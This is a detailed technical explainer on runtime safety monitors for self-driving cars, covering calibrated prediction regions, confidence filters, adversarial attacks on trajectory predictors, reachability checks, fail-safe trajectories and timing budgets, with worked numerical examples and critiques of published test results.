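Calibration fixes η before the drive, so Chakraborty and colleagues add a filter to react if the predictor starts failing on the road. The filter comes from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022). It considers two hypotheses about each forecast, initially equally likely: that the calibrated covariance is right (confidence β = 1), or that it should be 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as large (β = 0.3). At each step, the filter compares how likely the road user's observed position was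 under each hypothesis and updates their probabilities with Bayes' theorem. The average β, weighted by these probabilities, determines how much to enlarge the region.

For a single Gaussian mode, the calculation is short. If the road user turns up at squared distance V from the forecast, the odds in favour of high confidence change by a factor of:

(1/0.3) × exp(−0.35V)

At V = 0, the factor is 3.3, and average confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.84. At V = 10, a little over three standard deviations away, the factor is 0.1, and average confidence drops to 0.36.

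A long run of good forecasts could make the filter slow to change. Ten observations that each double the odds raise them from even to about 1,000 to 1, and a surprise at V = 10 would lower them only to about 100 to 1. Nakamura and Bansal prevent this by mixing a little of the original 50–50 belief back in at every step.

In two of the FORCE-OPT variants, the monitor stops using the calibrated regions when confidence falls below 0.75. One variant uses full worst-case sets instead. The other computes the worst case within three standard deviations of the predicted steering and acceleration. Taken literally, the published settings start every road user at 0.65, below the threshold, so the monitor would use the fallback set for a newly detected car until the predictor had forecast its motion well. This default is sensible, though it probably adds some false alarms.

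The filter can react to a change in driving only after the change shows in the observations. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² is only 4 centimetres behind its constant-speed position after a tenth of a second, and 1 metre behind after half a second. Nakamura and Bansal apply the filter to observed steering and acceleration, which reveal braking sooner than position does. In their example, a driver at a junction unexpectedly makes a U-turn. The ego vehicle detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would without the filter, which gives it enough time to stop.

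Another drawback is that any bad forecast lowers confidence, even if the other car turned away from the ego vehicle. Farid, Veer and colleagues address this in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* with a detector that raises an alarm only when things turn out worse for the ego vehicle than forecast. The detector draws M possible futures from the predictor and computes a cost for each, for example based on how close the cars come. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as nearly all of these.

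The detector has proven upper limits on its rates of missed failures and false alarms, but the two limits always add up to 100%. For example, suppose it uses 20 sampled costs and raises an alarm only when the real cost is at least as high as all of them. If a failure is defined as a cost in the worst tenth of the forecast, the limits are 12% for false alarms and 88% for misses. The detector did much better in tests, where both rates were low. It took less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner had already computed the costs.

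### The test in Singapore and Boston

Chakraborty and colleagues tested FORCE-OPT on nuScenes, a dataset of about 15 hours of driving in Singapore and Boston. They trained the predictor only on the Singapore data and tested it on both cities, so the Boston results show how it performs on unfamiliar roads.

The recordings contain no crashes, so the researchers had to make unsafe plans. They found scenes where the paths of the ego vehicle and another road user came close together, and computed a new ego trajectory that reached the closest point at the same moment as the other road user. The new trajectory had to obey limits on how a car can move, while the other road user kept to its recorded path.

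| Method | Missed, Singapore | False alarms, Singapore | Coverage, Singapore | Missed, Boston | False alarms, Boston | Coverage, Boston | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated 99% region | 33.33% | 1.19% | 54.76% | 51.85% | 1.18% | 62.85% | 0.001 s |
| Nakamura and Bansal | 36.36% | 7.33% | 86.84% | 55.56% | 7.27% | 88.99% | 0.155 s |
| Lindemann and colleagues | 0% | 31.12% | 89.50% | 9.26% | 36.38% | 88.02% | 0.005 s |
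| FORCE-OPT | 3.03% | 8.62% | 89.95% | 12.96% | 5.22% | 90.06% | 0.022 s |
| FORCE-OPT with filter | 0% | 15.57% | 93.94% | 7.41% | 9.16% | 93.57% | 0.023 s |
| FORCE-OPT, switching to worst case within predicted limits | 0% | 13.35% | 94.90% | 3.70% | 9.85% | 95.07% | 0.210 s |
| FORCE-OPT, switching to full worst case | 0% | 24.43% | 96.01% | 0% | 21.15% | 96.06% | 0.079 s |
| Worst case within predicted limits | 0% | 19.68% | 97.40% | 3.70% | 17.08% | 97.45% | 0.187 s |
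| Full worst case | 0% | 43.73% | 99.53% | 0% | 45.42% | 99.46% | 0.056 s |

The uncalibrated regions missed a third of the unsafe plans in Singapore and half of them in Boston, while the calibrated FORCE-OPT missed 3% and 13%. Compared with worst-case sets, FORCE-OPT cut false alarms from 44% to 9% in Singapore and from 45% to 5% in Boston.

Lindemann and colleagues draw one circle around the single most likely forecast. If some cars turn off where the predictor expects them to go straight, the circle has to be wide enough to reach them, so it also covers a lot of road that nobody will use. FORCE-OPT can predict several possible paths, or modes, and put a small ellipse around each. Going from one mode to five reduced the enlargement needed at the sixth time step from a factor of 53 to 32, and also reduced false alarms.

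A buyer should not choose a predictor for its average error alone. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) compared predictors' average errors with how well a car drove when it used them in 9,059 scenarios, and found only a weak relationship. They argue that in critical scenes, such as busy junctions, forecasting every plausible manoeuvre matters more than a low average error.

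Nakamura and Bansal's filter may have performed poorly because of how the baseline was set up. According to the paper, its control limits enclosed only 3% of the probability around the mean. Unless that is a misprint, the limits excluded nearly everything a driver might do, and we can learn little about their approach from the test.

### How far to trust these numbers

Chakraborty and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the two error rates, which makes FORCE-OPT the best in Singapore. This average gives missed collisions and false alarms equal weight, so someone who cares mostly about misses would prefer one of the variants that switch to worst-case sets. The variant with the best average in Boston takes 0.21 seconds per check, which is too slow for the 0.1-second deadline in the sample requirement.

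All the miss rates for Singapore are multiples of 1/33, and all those for Boston are multiples of 1/54, so there were probably only 33 unsafe plans in Singapore and 54 in Boston. Larger multiples of 33 and 54 would also fit, but only if every number of misses for a city happened to share the same factor.

If a monitor misses none of n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 9% for 33 cases and 5% for 54. A monitor with zero misses in the table could therefore still miss one unsafe plan in eleven or twelve in Singapore. FORCE-OPT's 3.03% would be a single miss, with an upper limit near 14%. Its rise to seven misses in Boston could be due to chance, since an increase at least that large would occur about 12% of the time if the true rates were equal.

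The kind of unsafe plan matters more than the number. Each one collides with the other road user's recorded motion, which was mostly ordinary driving that a predictor should forecast well. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence of performance during emergency braking or sudden swerves, which worst-case sets are meant to cover.

Coverage also fell short, at about 90% against a target of 95%. The size of the calibration set cannot explain this. With 35,220 independent examples, one can be 99% confident that the true failure rate is at most 5.8%. (The paper subtracts this allowance for limited data instead of adding it, apparently by mistake, since having less data cannot strengthen a guarantee.)

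A likelier explanation is that FORCE-OPT calibrates each of the six time steps separately, while the coverage figure counts whole trajectories. If 5% of futures lie outside the region at each step, between 5% and 30% lie outside at least once. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this by dividing the allowed failure rate by the number of steps, so each of six steps would get 0.83%. Their method reached only 89.50% coverage in this comparison, which suggests the test omitted the division for their method too.

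The false alarm rates are still far too high if every alarm makes the car brake. At ten verdicts a second, a rate of 8.62% means nearly one false alarm a second. Even the worst-case sets left out about one real future in 200, so their limits were not strictly worst-case either.

### Calibrating the clearance or the verdict

A monitor can directly calibrate a quantity such as the clearance a plan will leave, rather than the predicted motion of other road users. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) predict the clearance between the ego vehicle and other road users along the chosen trajectory. The calibration score is the predicted clearance minus the recorded clearance. While driving, the monitor subtracts a high percentile of these scores from each new prediction and accepts the trajectory if the result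 is zero or more.

This solves two problems. First, the recorded clearance includes all road users, even ones the predictor ignored, so there is no need to combine separate guarantees. Second, a planner that picks the best-looking of 15 candidates will tend to pick one for which the forecast was too optimistic, and calibrating on chosen trajectories measures that bias.

Chang and Ahmed tested this on 300 drives from the nuPlan collection, half for calibration and half for testing, with a four-second horizon and a 10% allowed failure rate. With a single forecast, they had to subtract 1.43 metres, and the monitor accepted 69% of trajectories. Averaging the worst 10% or 30% of sampled forecasts instead reduced the correction to 0.03 metres and raised acceptance to 87%. The clearance guarantee held in 93% to 97% of the test drives.

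With the averaged forecasts, 3 of the 131 accepted trajectories overlapped another road user in the recording. That is within the guarantee, which limits how often a trajectory is both accepted and unsafe but not the share of accepted trajectories that are unsafe. Some of those overlaps might not have happened on the road, because the recorded drivers were responding to a different ego trajectory.

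The drawback is that the guarantee covers the planner, predictor and monitor together, so engineers have to recalibrate after changing any of them. Calibration also depends on location. For the single forecast, calibrating each city separately gave a correction of 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore, although with only 50 calibration drives per city, a few bad forecasts can produce a difference that large.

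Marques and colleagues calibrate the monitor's verdict directly. They draw the planned trajectory on the front camera image and give the result to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. They calibrate on unsafe examples separately, so the guarantee limits the share of unsafe plans that the monitor misses, here to at most 10%. This is much closer to what a buyer needs than coverage of other road users' motion, but it requires many examples of collisions, which in practice must come from simulation.

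In the CARLA driving simulator, the two models Marques and colleagues tried flagged 5% and 39% of the colliding plans before calibration, and 90% and 88% afterwards. False alarms rose to 52% and 44%. The worst-case sets in the nuScenes test had about as many false alarms and no misses, though on different data, so these results don't yet justify replacing geometry with a vision-language model. Such a model might still catch hazards missing from the list of detected objects. The guarantee is also less reliable than one might expect from 15,321 test frames, because the whole dataset came from 30 scenarios and, as Marques and colleagues acknowledge, neighbouring frames are too alike to satisfy the exchangeability condition.

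### Learning each driver's limits on the road

A monitor can also learn from the particular driver in front of it. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ellipse of the other driver's likely accelerations, forwards, backwards and sideways. Whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the software replaces it with a small one that contains both the old ellipse and the new observation. It then computes the forward reachable set from those accelerations. The ellipse never shrinks, so a driver who has been aggressive continues to get extra room.

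The weakness is that a driver who has braked gently so far may brake hard. Suppose the front car, 40 metres ahead at 15 m/s, has never braked harder than 2 m/s² and the ellipse allows no more than that. The monitor then calculates that the car needs at least 56 metres to stop, which puts its rear bumper at 96 metres or beyond. Plan B (1.5 seconds at 20 m/s, then braking) ends at 63 metres, so the monitor accepts it. If the front car then brakes fully, the cars collide unless the ego vehicle abandons the plan in time.

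Yang and colleagues note that their method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the starting data include the worst-case accelerations. But the ellipse is then at least as large as the worst case from the start, and learning cannot shrink it. Choosing the starting ellipse is the same kind of decision as choosing a fixed braking limit.

### Attacks on predictors

The errors so far have been accidental, but someone could also drive in a way designed to mislead the predictor. In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed vehicles' past movements by less than 0.45 metres and got predictors to forecast the wrong manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of attempts. They needed only the network's outputs, with no knowledge of its internals.

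Some predictors fail much more easily than others. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) attacked two predictors by altering recordings from German roundabouts in ways a real car could drive. Changes of up to 0.25 metres raised the average error of Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, but raised that of ADAPT only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres. Because Trajectron++ had the lower error on unaltered data, an engineer who compared the two on that data alone would have picked the more fragile predictor.

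Schumann and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the observed motion 20 times and averages the resulting forecasts. When they also used noise in training, the error of Trajectron++ under the same attack fell to 0.49 metres, but its error without an attack tripled to 0.38 metres. Averaging could also cause a problem for a monitor if it merged a left turn and a right turn into a forecast of going straight.

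Conformal calibration does not by itself protect against attacks. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can break the exchangeability on which the coverage guarantee depends. The prediction region may then exclude the other road user's actual trajectory, or grow so large that the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

Theorists have begun to work out how much of the guarantee holds under attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds how far coverage can fall when an attacker can change the input only by a known amount. Engineers can also deliberately attack the calibration data, and *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which this keeps coverage close to its target. Those conditions depend on how strong the attacks are during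 calibration and in use. Both approaches need an assumption about the strongest attack, just as a worst-case set needs one about the hardest braking.

Worst-case sets are much harder to distort this way because they depend only on the road user's current state and the assumed limits. A small false shift in position moves the set by no more than that shift. The confidence filter can bring these sets into use, but only after the road user has visibly departed from the forecast.

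## Checking that the car can follow the plan and still reach safety

Every calculation so far assumes that the ego vehicle drives exactly as planned. A real car drifts sideways and may brake less than its software commands, so it can hit something that the planned path would have missed. The monitor also has to check beyond the end of the plan, because a car with clear road ahead may already be unable to stop in time.

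### Grip, steering and braking limits

Braking and cornering share the same tyre grip. Engineers express this with the friction circle:

√(a_long² + a_lat²) ≤ a_max

Here a_long is the acceleration or braking along the road. The sideways acceleration, a_lat, is the speed squared times the curvature κ of the path. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use this to limit how sharply the car may turn at speed v:

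|κ| ≤ √(a_max² − a_long²) / v²

At 20 m/s with 8 m/s² of grip, the tightest curve a car can take without braking has a radius of 50 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² leaves 5.3 m/s² for cornering, so the smallest radius rises to 76 metres. Braking at the full 8 m/s² leaves nothing for cornering, so the car can only go straight.

The two-car example assumes a straight road. In a bend with a radius of 60 metres, the ego vehicle would need 6.7 m/s² of lateral acceleration to stay in its lane at 20 m/s, so it could at first brake at only 4.4 m/s². More grip would become available for braking as it slowed, and it would stop in 29.6 metres, compared with 25 on the straight road.

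The steering and brakes also have limits. Pek and Althoff restrict how fast the curvature can change, and limit jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, to 10 m/s³. In the example so far, the brakes work instantly. If braking instead built up at 10 m/s³, it would take 0.8 seconds to reach 8 m/s², and the car would need 32.8 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

### How far the car may stray

The car may not follow a plan exactly even if the plan respects all these limits. A tracking controller keeps comparing the car's measured position, heading and speed with the plan and corrects the steering and acceleration, but sensor noise, wind and rough roads always leave some error. Schürmann, Heß and colleagues, in *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, call a plan drivable if every place the car might occupy while following it is free. By this definition, an error of 30 centimetres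 is harmless on an empty road but can make a plan undrivable between parked cars.

Althoff and Dolan point out that a fixed margin around the car, the simplest allowance, cannot suit every manoeuvre. A car can stray by more than a metre when it swerves hard, but even a margin of less than a metre could stop it from creeping through a narrow gap. They instead compute the ego vehicle's forward reachable set along the plan, using a model of the car combined with its controller and allowing for any sensor error and disturbance within chosen bounds. In their tests, these bounds included 6 centimetres for position and 0.06 m/s for speed.

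The car's equations are nonlinear, so the software replaces them with linear ones for each hundredth of a second and adds enough uncertainty to cover the difference. It has to estimate how much to add and then check that the amount was large enough. If it wasn't, the software rejects the plan instead of trying again, which keeps the computing time predictable.

In the example, Plan A (one second at 20 m/s, then braking at 6 m/s²) stops the ego vehicle with 0.7 metres to spare. If the vehicle were 6 centimetres further forward and 0.06 m/s faster than measured, and the controller never corrected these errors, they would use up 0.3 metres of that margin. Weak brakes matter more, because deceleration only 2.2% below the planned value would use up the whole margin.

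Althoff and Dolan set some of their noise bounds at three standard deviations of the manufacturer's specified error, which covers 99.7% of readings if the noise is normally distributed. A sensor that reports 100 times a second would then exceed its bound about once every four seconds. A single such reading has little effect on the motion of a two-tonne car, but the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

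Engineers estimate the error of a simple car model by conformance testing. They compare the model with recorded drives or a more detailed simulation, and widen its uncertainty until its predictions cover everything they observed. In Althoff (2015), *Provably Safe Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, a search algorithm tries to push a simulation with 28 state variables outside the range that the simple model allows. Each success widens the range. The search can't rule out further exceptions, and Althoff notes that proving a bound would be as hard as verifying the detailed model.

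Schürmann and colleagues do this testing before deployment and don't update the model on the road, so worn tyres or ice could later make the car behave outside the model's bounds. A run-time check of the model, like the one for Autoware's controller, detects some of these cases.

### Testing every instant

The monitor can now compare the two sides. It divides the horizon into short intervals and requires, for each interval from t₁ to t₂:

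E([t₁, t₂]) ∩ O([t₁, t₂]) = ∅

E is the area the ego vehicle might cover during a given time interval, including possible deviations from the plan, and O is the area all other road users might cover during that interval. The monitor compares E and O only within the same interval. If it compared areas from different times, it would reject any plan to follow another car, because the ego vehicle soon reaches road that the car ahead has just left.

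However often a monitor tests at separate instants, it can miss a glancing collision that is brief enough. Suppose two cars, each 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, cross at right angles at 20 m/s. Each spends 0.35 seconds in the square where their paths cross. If one enters 0.34 seconds after the other, they overlap for only 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in the earlier head-on example. A monitor that tested ten times a second would miss this collision nine times out of ten.

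The test is still sound with longer intervals, but the car covers a greater length of road in each one. At 20 m/s, an interval of 0.01 seconds adds 0.2 metres to that length, and an interval of 0.25 seconds adds 5 metres.

### Collision-free plans that end too late

Suppose a monitor checks only the first 1.5 seconds of Plan B, during which the ego vehicle holds 20 m/s. If the front car brakes fully from the start, its rear bumper is at 53.5 metres by the end of that time and the ego vehicle's front bumper is at 30 metres. The cars have not collided, and the gap between them is 23.5 metres. But the front car will move only another 0.6 metres and the ego vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, so it will crash unless it can swerve.

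In an inevitable collision state, every motion the ego vehicle can still make leads to a collision. Gould and colleagues suspect that such a state led to one of the crashes in their 2026 racing simulations. Pek and Althoff note that finding these states in general traffic takes a lot of computation, and that most methods reduce it by assuming a single predicted motion for each road user.

The monitor looks for "invariably safe" states, from which the ego vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely. It doesn't need to find every such state, because missing some only causes false alarms.

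Pek and Althoff use two distances to find safe states quickly. One is the safe following distance, calculated much as in RSS. The other is the gap the ego vehicle needs to swerve into a free neighbouring lane. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 8 m/s² of grip, the ego vehicle in the example needs 16.9 metres to brake and 12.3 metres to swerve.

The swerving figure looks too optimistic. It comes from this formula for the time needed to move sideways by a distance d:

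t = √(2d/a_lat) + reaction time

For a 3.5-metre lane, the car would still be moving sideways at 7.5 m/s when it reached the next lane. If it also has to straighten out by then, the required gap grows to nearly 19 metres, more than it needs for braking. The monitor therefore can't rely on the smaller gap alone and has to check a complete evasive trajectory, which Pek and Althoff's planner also computes.

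### Committing to a short stretch at a time

Plan B needs 63.3 metres and only 54.1 are available, so the monitor rejects the full plan. The car can still drive the beginning of it, because the safety layer of Pek and colleagues checks only the first part of each plan, joined to a fail-safe trajectory. If this combination passes, the layer stores it and the car starts to drive it. Otherwise, the car continues with the combination already stored.

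In the example, the car travels 2 metres in the first 0.1 seconds of Plan B, then another 25 metres while braking to a stop at 8 m/s². The total is 27 metres and 54.1 are available, so the pair passes.

The car keeps moving while the check runs, so Althoff and Dolan make each new plan branch off from the old one where the car will be when the check finishes. Pek and colleagues keep the approved motion in redundant memory, so that the car can still carry it out if the computer running the checks fails.

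### Finding the latest branching point

Designers usually want a safety system to step in as late as possible, so Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory at the deadline that Hanselaar and colleagues call the last safe intervention time. With 54.1 metres available, the deadline is about 1.45 seconds into Plan B, or 1.15 seconds after allowing for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

Pek and colleagues find the branching point by binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range. In the example, braking from the start is safe and braking after 1.5 seconds is not. Braking after 0.75 seconds takes 40 metres and passes the test. The next three tests, at 1.13, 1.31 and 1.41 seconds, also pass, so the branching point lies between 1.41 and 1.5 seconds. The software can stop the search at any time and use the latest point that passed.

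A late branching point requires harder braking. If the ego vehicle branches off after 1.41 seconds, it has to brake at almost 8 m/s² and stops less than a metre from where the front car could be. If it branches off after half a second, it can stop in the same space by braking at 4.6 m/s². Gentler braking is more comfortable and leaves some braking power in reserve, but the car has to abandon its plan sooner.

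### Planning the fallback

The fallback must be ready within a fraction of a second, so Pek and Althoff compute it with convex optimisation, as FORCE-OPT does for its ellipses. Steering around obstacles is not a convex problem, because passing on the left and on the right are separate solutions. Pek and Althoff make it convex by choosing the side beforehand and planning speed and steering separately.

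The speed calculation comes first. It minimises a cost that is essentially:

∫ (a² + 2j²) dt

Here a is acceleration and j is jerk, and extra penalties discourage harsh braking. At each moment, the car must stay behind the nearest point the front car could occupy, and its speed, acceleration and jerk must stay within their limits. Once the solver has fixed the speed, the equations for steering become linear. The solver then finds a path that keeps the car, represented by three overlapping circles, between the left and right edges of the free space.

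If braking alone can avoid every obstacle, the planner doesn't swerve. Otherwise, it calculates how much grip the swerve needs and limits braking to the grip that remains.

The fallback may end with the ego vehicle following another car at a safe distance. That distance grows with the square of the speed, but the solver accepts only linear constraints. Pek and Althoff therefore replace the curve of distance against speed with straight segments that never lie below it. For braking at 8 m/s² and speeds up to 20 m/s, a single segment would overestimate the required distance by up to 6.25 metres, and four equal segments by at most 0.4 metres.

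Planning speed and steering separately can miss manoeuvres that require close coordination of the two. The solver then finds no fallback, and the car keeps its stored one. This makes the monitor less permissive but still sound.

### The argument for safety at all times

Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car always has a safe motion to follow. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place, and its stored motion is to stay there. Suppose that it is following a verified motion in some cycle. If the next proposal passes the check, the car has a new verified motion. If the proposal fails, the car still has the rest of the old motion, which leads to a safe end state. Either way, it has a verified motion for the next cycle, and therefore for every later cycle.

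The proof depends on these premises:

- The car starts in a safe state with a verified motion stored.
- Every fail-safe trajectory ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
- Perception detects every relevant road user and obstacle, with errors inside the assumed bounds, and the map shows correctly where the car may drive.
- Other road users stay within the behaviour set for as long as the stored motion lasts, and afterwards as far as the safe end state requires.
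- The ego vehicle stays within its own computed reachable set, which requires the assumed grip, braking and sensor accuracy.
- The intersection test covers every instant up to the end of the fail-safe trajectory.
- The car switches to a new motion only after the check has finished, and from a state that the check covered.
- The memory, controller, brakes and steering work well enough to carry out the stored motion.

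The premise about other road users is the hardest to guarantee. When someone breaks a traffic rule, the software widens its prediction for that person, but it checked the stored motion against the narrower prediction, so the car may be left with no verified motion. Althoff and Dolan simulate a case in which an oncoming vehicle leaves its lane after 5.9 seconds. The ego vehicle plans to brake and can stop before the other vehicle could reach it. The other vehicle might still hit it, but the ego vehicle would be stationary.

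### Evidence from test drives

Althoff and Dolan's 2014 paper reports an early test of these ideas on a real car. A Cadillac SRX made the same double lane change 27 times at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) on a former steelworks site in Pittsburgh. Fourteen runs were over potholes and loose tarmac, and 13 were on a better surface. The obstacle and the other traffic were virtual. When the researchers moved an oncoming vehicle 25 metres closer, the software rejected the overtaking manoeuvre, and the verified alternative was to stop behind the obstacle.

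The runs were weak evidence that the reachable set was large enough, because Althoff and Dolan built the set's starting states from the recorded starts of the same runs. They expected more variation in other places and weather. They also couldn't command the car's acceleration directly, so they drove at constant speed and didn't test how closely the car followed its braking manoeuvre. Verifying the 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds, but they estimated that the car would need an answer within about 0.1 seconds if a child stepped into the road.

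Pek and Althoff later tested complete fallbacks in 127 runs with a BMW 7 Series. In some runs, they used a planner that set random speeds, made the car weave from side to side and didn't account for a foam car in its lane. The BMW braked or swerved in time. In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. Its sideways acceleration didn't exceed 4.8 m/s² in any run, so the tests didn't come close to the 8 m/s² the planner was allowed.

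There were no collisions, but the moving road users were simulated. The researchers also chose the situations, so the runs were not a random sample of dangerous situations. Even if they had been, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes more complex tests on recorded traffic from three scenes in the Munich area: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change in dense traffic, and a pedestrian stepping into the road while looking at a phone. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* appears to report the same experiments.

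Pek tested three planners on the left turn and the pedestrian scene, including one that ignored all other traffic. With that planner, the safety layer intervened more often and braked at up to 6 m/s² before the left turn, but the car still completed the turn after waiting less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the car averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a planner that took traffic into account.

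The software normally assumes that pedestrians don't step out in front of passing cars. The pedestrian result depends on Pek having removed this assumption for the person with the phone before that person crossed. On the road, other software would have to detect the danger early enough to do the same. The recorded road users also couldn't react to the simulated car.

To see how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff applied it to four drives by a human driver in March 2019. They treated the driver's current control input as the plan. In the drive with the most interventions, which lasted about 23 minutes, 101 of 6,157 checks failed:

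| Reason | Failed checks | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| Solver failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

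Counting the 18 cases of uncertain measurements as justified is generous, because the road may well have been safe. Even without them, there were 54 false alarms in one short drive. Some came in runs, and the longest unnecessary fallback would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The sample requirement allows unnecessary braking only once in 100 hours, so this prototype was far from meeting it. Right-of-way rules and a more reliable solver would remove most of the false alarms without changing the method.

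Pek also had 31 participants compare adaptive cruise control with and without such a layer in a driving simulator. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four of five scenarios. But only the version with the layer received information about vehicles cutting in, which may explain much of the difference.

These tests show that the method can run on a real car, but they are several years old. Waymo's and NVIDIA's descriptions of their current monitors include no comparable results.

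### When stopping is not safe

A standstill is the simplest end state to verify, but the car must stop in a suitable place. Althoff gives a railway crossing as an example of where it must not stop. In the left-turn test, Pek allowed the fallback to end before or after the junction but never inside it.

Suppose a railway crossing begins 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the two-car example and is 10 metres across. The ego vehicle is 5 metres long, so its front bumper has to stop either before 30 metres or beyond 45. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it must start braking either within the first 0.25 seconds or between 1.0 and 1.45 seconds. A fallback that begins between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds therefore has to delay braking until the car can stop beyond the crossing.

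If the front car started 10 metres closer, it could stop with its rear bumper at 44.1 metres. The ego vehicle would then have no room beyond the crossing and would have to stop before it.

Binary search works poorly in this case. The first time it tests, 0.75 seconds, would leave the car on the crossing, so the search would discard all later times and converge on about 0.25 seconds. The result is safe, but the car might stop at the crossing when it could have driven over it.

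When Pek and Althoff plan a fallback in the current lane, they ignore following vehicles because the law requires those drivers to keep their distance. This fits their aim of never causing an accident, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane could still be hit from behind. A driver who comes round a bend at 36 m/s (130 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 162 metres to stop.

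The fallback can steer to the hard shoulder instead, if there is one and it is free. From a middle or fast lane, this takes longer and means crossing other lanes, so the monitor has to predict more traffic further ahead and will reject more plans. Ending at a safe following distance, as Koschi and Althoff allowed at higher speeds, avoids stopping in the lane. But the car needs its sensors to keep that distance, so this fallback won't work if they have failed.

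## Giving the verdict in time and acting on a rejection

A stored fallback protects the car only if the car starts it soon enough. Suppose again that the front car is 40 metres ahead at 15 m/s and brakes fully. The ego vehicle, at 20 m/s, has to start braking at 8 m/s² within about 1.45 seconds. It travels another 2 metres for every tenth of a second it delays.

### Where the time goes

The monitor shares those 1.45 seconds with the sensors, the rest of the software and the brakes. The numbers in the budget below are illustrative, except for the 0.3 seconds for the brakes, which is the longest braking delay Hanselaar and colleagues allow for.

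| Step | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next camera image | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Detecting that the front car is braking | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Predicting traffic and checking the plan | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Passing messages between computers | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 0.30 s | 6 m |
| Total | 0.60 s | 12 m |

This leaves 0.85 seconds to spare. But if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, the delay can be at most half a second. The ego vehicle then brakes a tenth of a second too late and hits the car in front at a closing speed of 4.8 m/s (17 km/h). Even an instant check would only just prevent the collision, because the monitor accounts for a sixth of the delay and the brakes for half.

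The brake delay also reduces the number of chances to replace a plan. Suppose the monitor has approved half a second of driving followed by braking. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the brake command has to go out after 0.2 seconds. At ten verdicts a second, that leaves time for two more verdicts instead of five.

The table leaves out the planner because the car already has its fallback. Planning an escape after the rejection could take much longer. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a plan check and a recovery planner to existing driving models and tests the combination in simulation. The ordinary planner took 0.6 seconds per call on average, as long as the whole budget above, and one call in twenty took more than 1.3 seconds. Checking a batch of trajectories took 0.08 seconds on average.

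Another driver can suddenly shorten the time available. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff calculate the time to react, which is how long a vehicle can wait before starting an evasive manoeuvre. In their example, a car 15 metres ahead at 13.5 m/s moves into the ego vehicle's lane and may then brake fully. The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and would need a gap of nearly 20 metres to avoid a collision by braking, so it has to swerve, and its time to react is 0.15 seconds. The first four steps of the budget take twice that long, so the ego vehicle needs a swerve ready before the other car cuts in.

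The calculation itself can be fast. In a scene with four other vehicles, Pek and Althoff computed the safe states and checked whether a trajectory ended in one of them in under 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the time to predict the other vehicles' motion.

### Average and worst-case run time

Even the slowest check must meet the deadline, so a good average time is not enough. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025, *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*) built a supervisor that runs on separate hardware from the driving software. It uses a single 800 MHz processor core with a real-time operating system, which runs tasks on a predictable schedule. They compared it with a 5.1 GHz desktop running ordinary Linux on the same recorded trajectories.

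| Run time per trajectory | Real-time processor | Desktop system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Slowest observed | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Largest deviation from the average | 0.10 ms | 1.36 ms |

The desktop was six times faster on average, but its slowest check took longer than any on the real-time processor. Three further runs of 10,000 trajectories each on the real-time processor gave similarly steady times. A check slower than any observed remains possible. The timing of messages between computers was less predictable than that of the check, with occasional extra delays under heavy load.

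A complete plan monitor would also take longer than 1.1 milliseconds. The prototype checks whether the car can physically drive the trajectory, using limits on acceleration, curvature and turning rate, and scores how plausible the trajectory looks. It does not yet check for collisions, partly because the small processor lacks the computing power for a full check.

The run time of collision checks also varies more, because it depends on how many people and vehicles are nearby. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this number can range from a few to more than 100 at a busy urban junction. Ignoring some of these people and vehicles would save time, but the check could then miss a collision.

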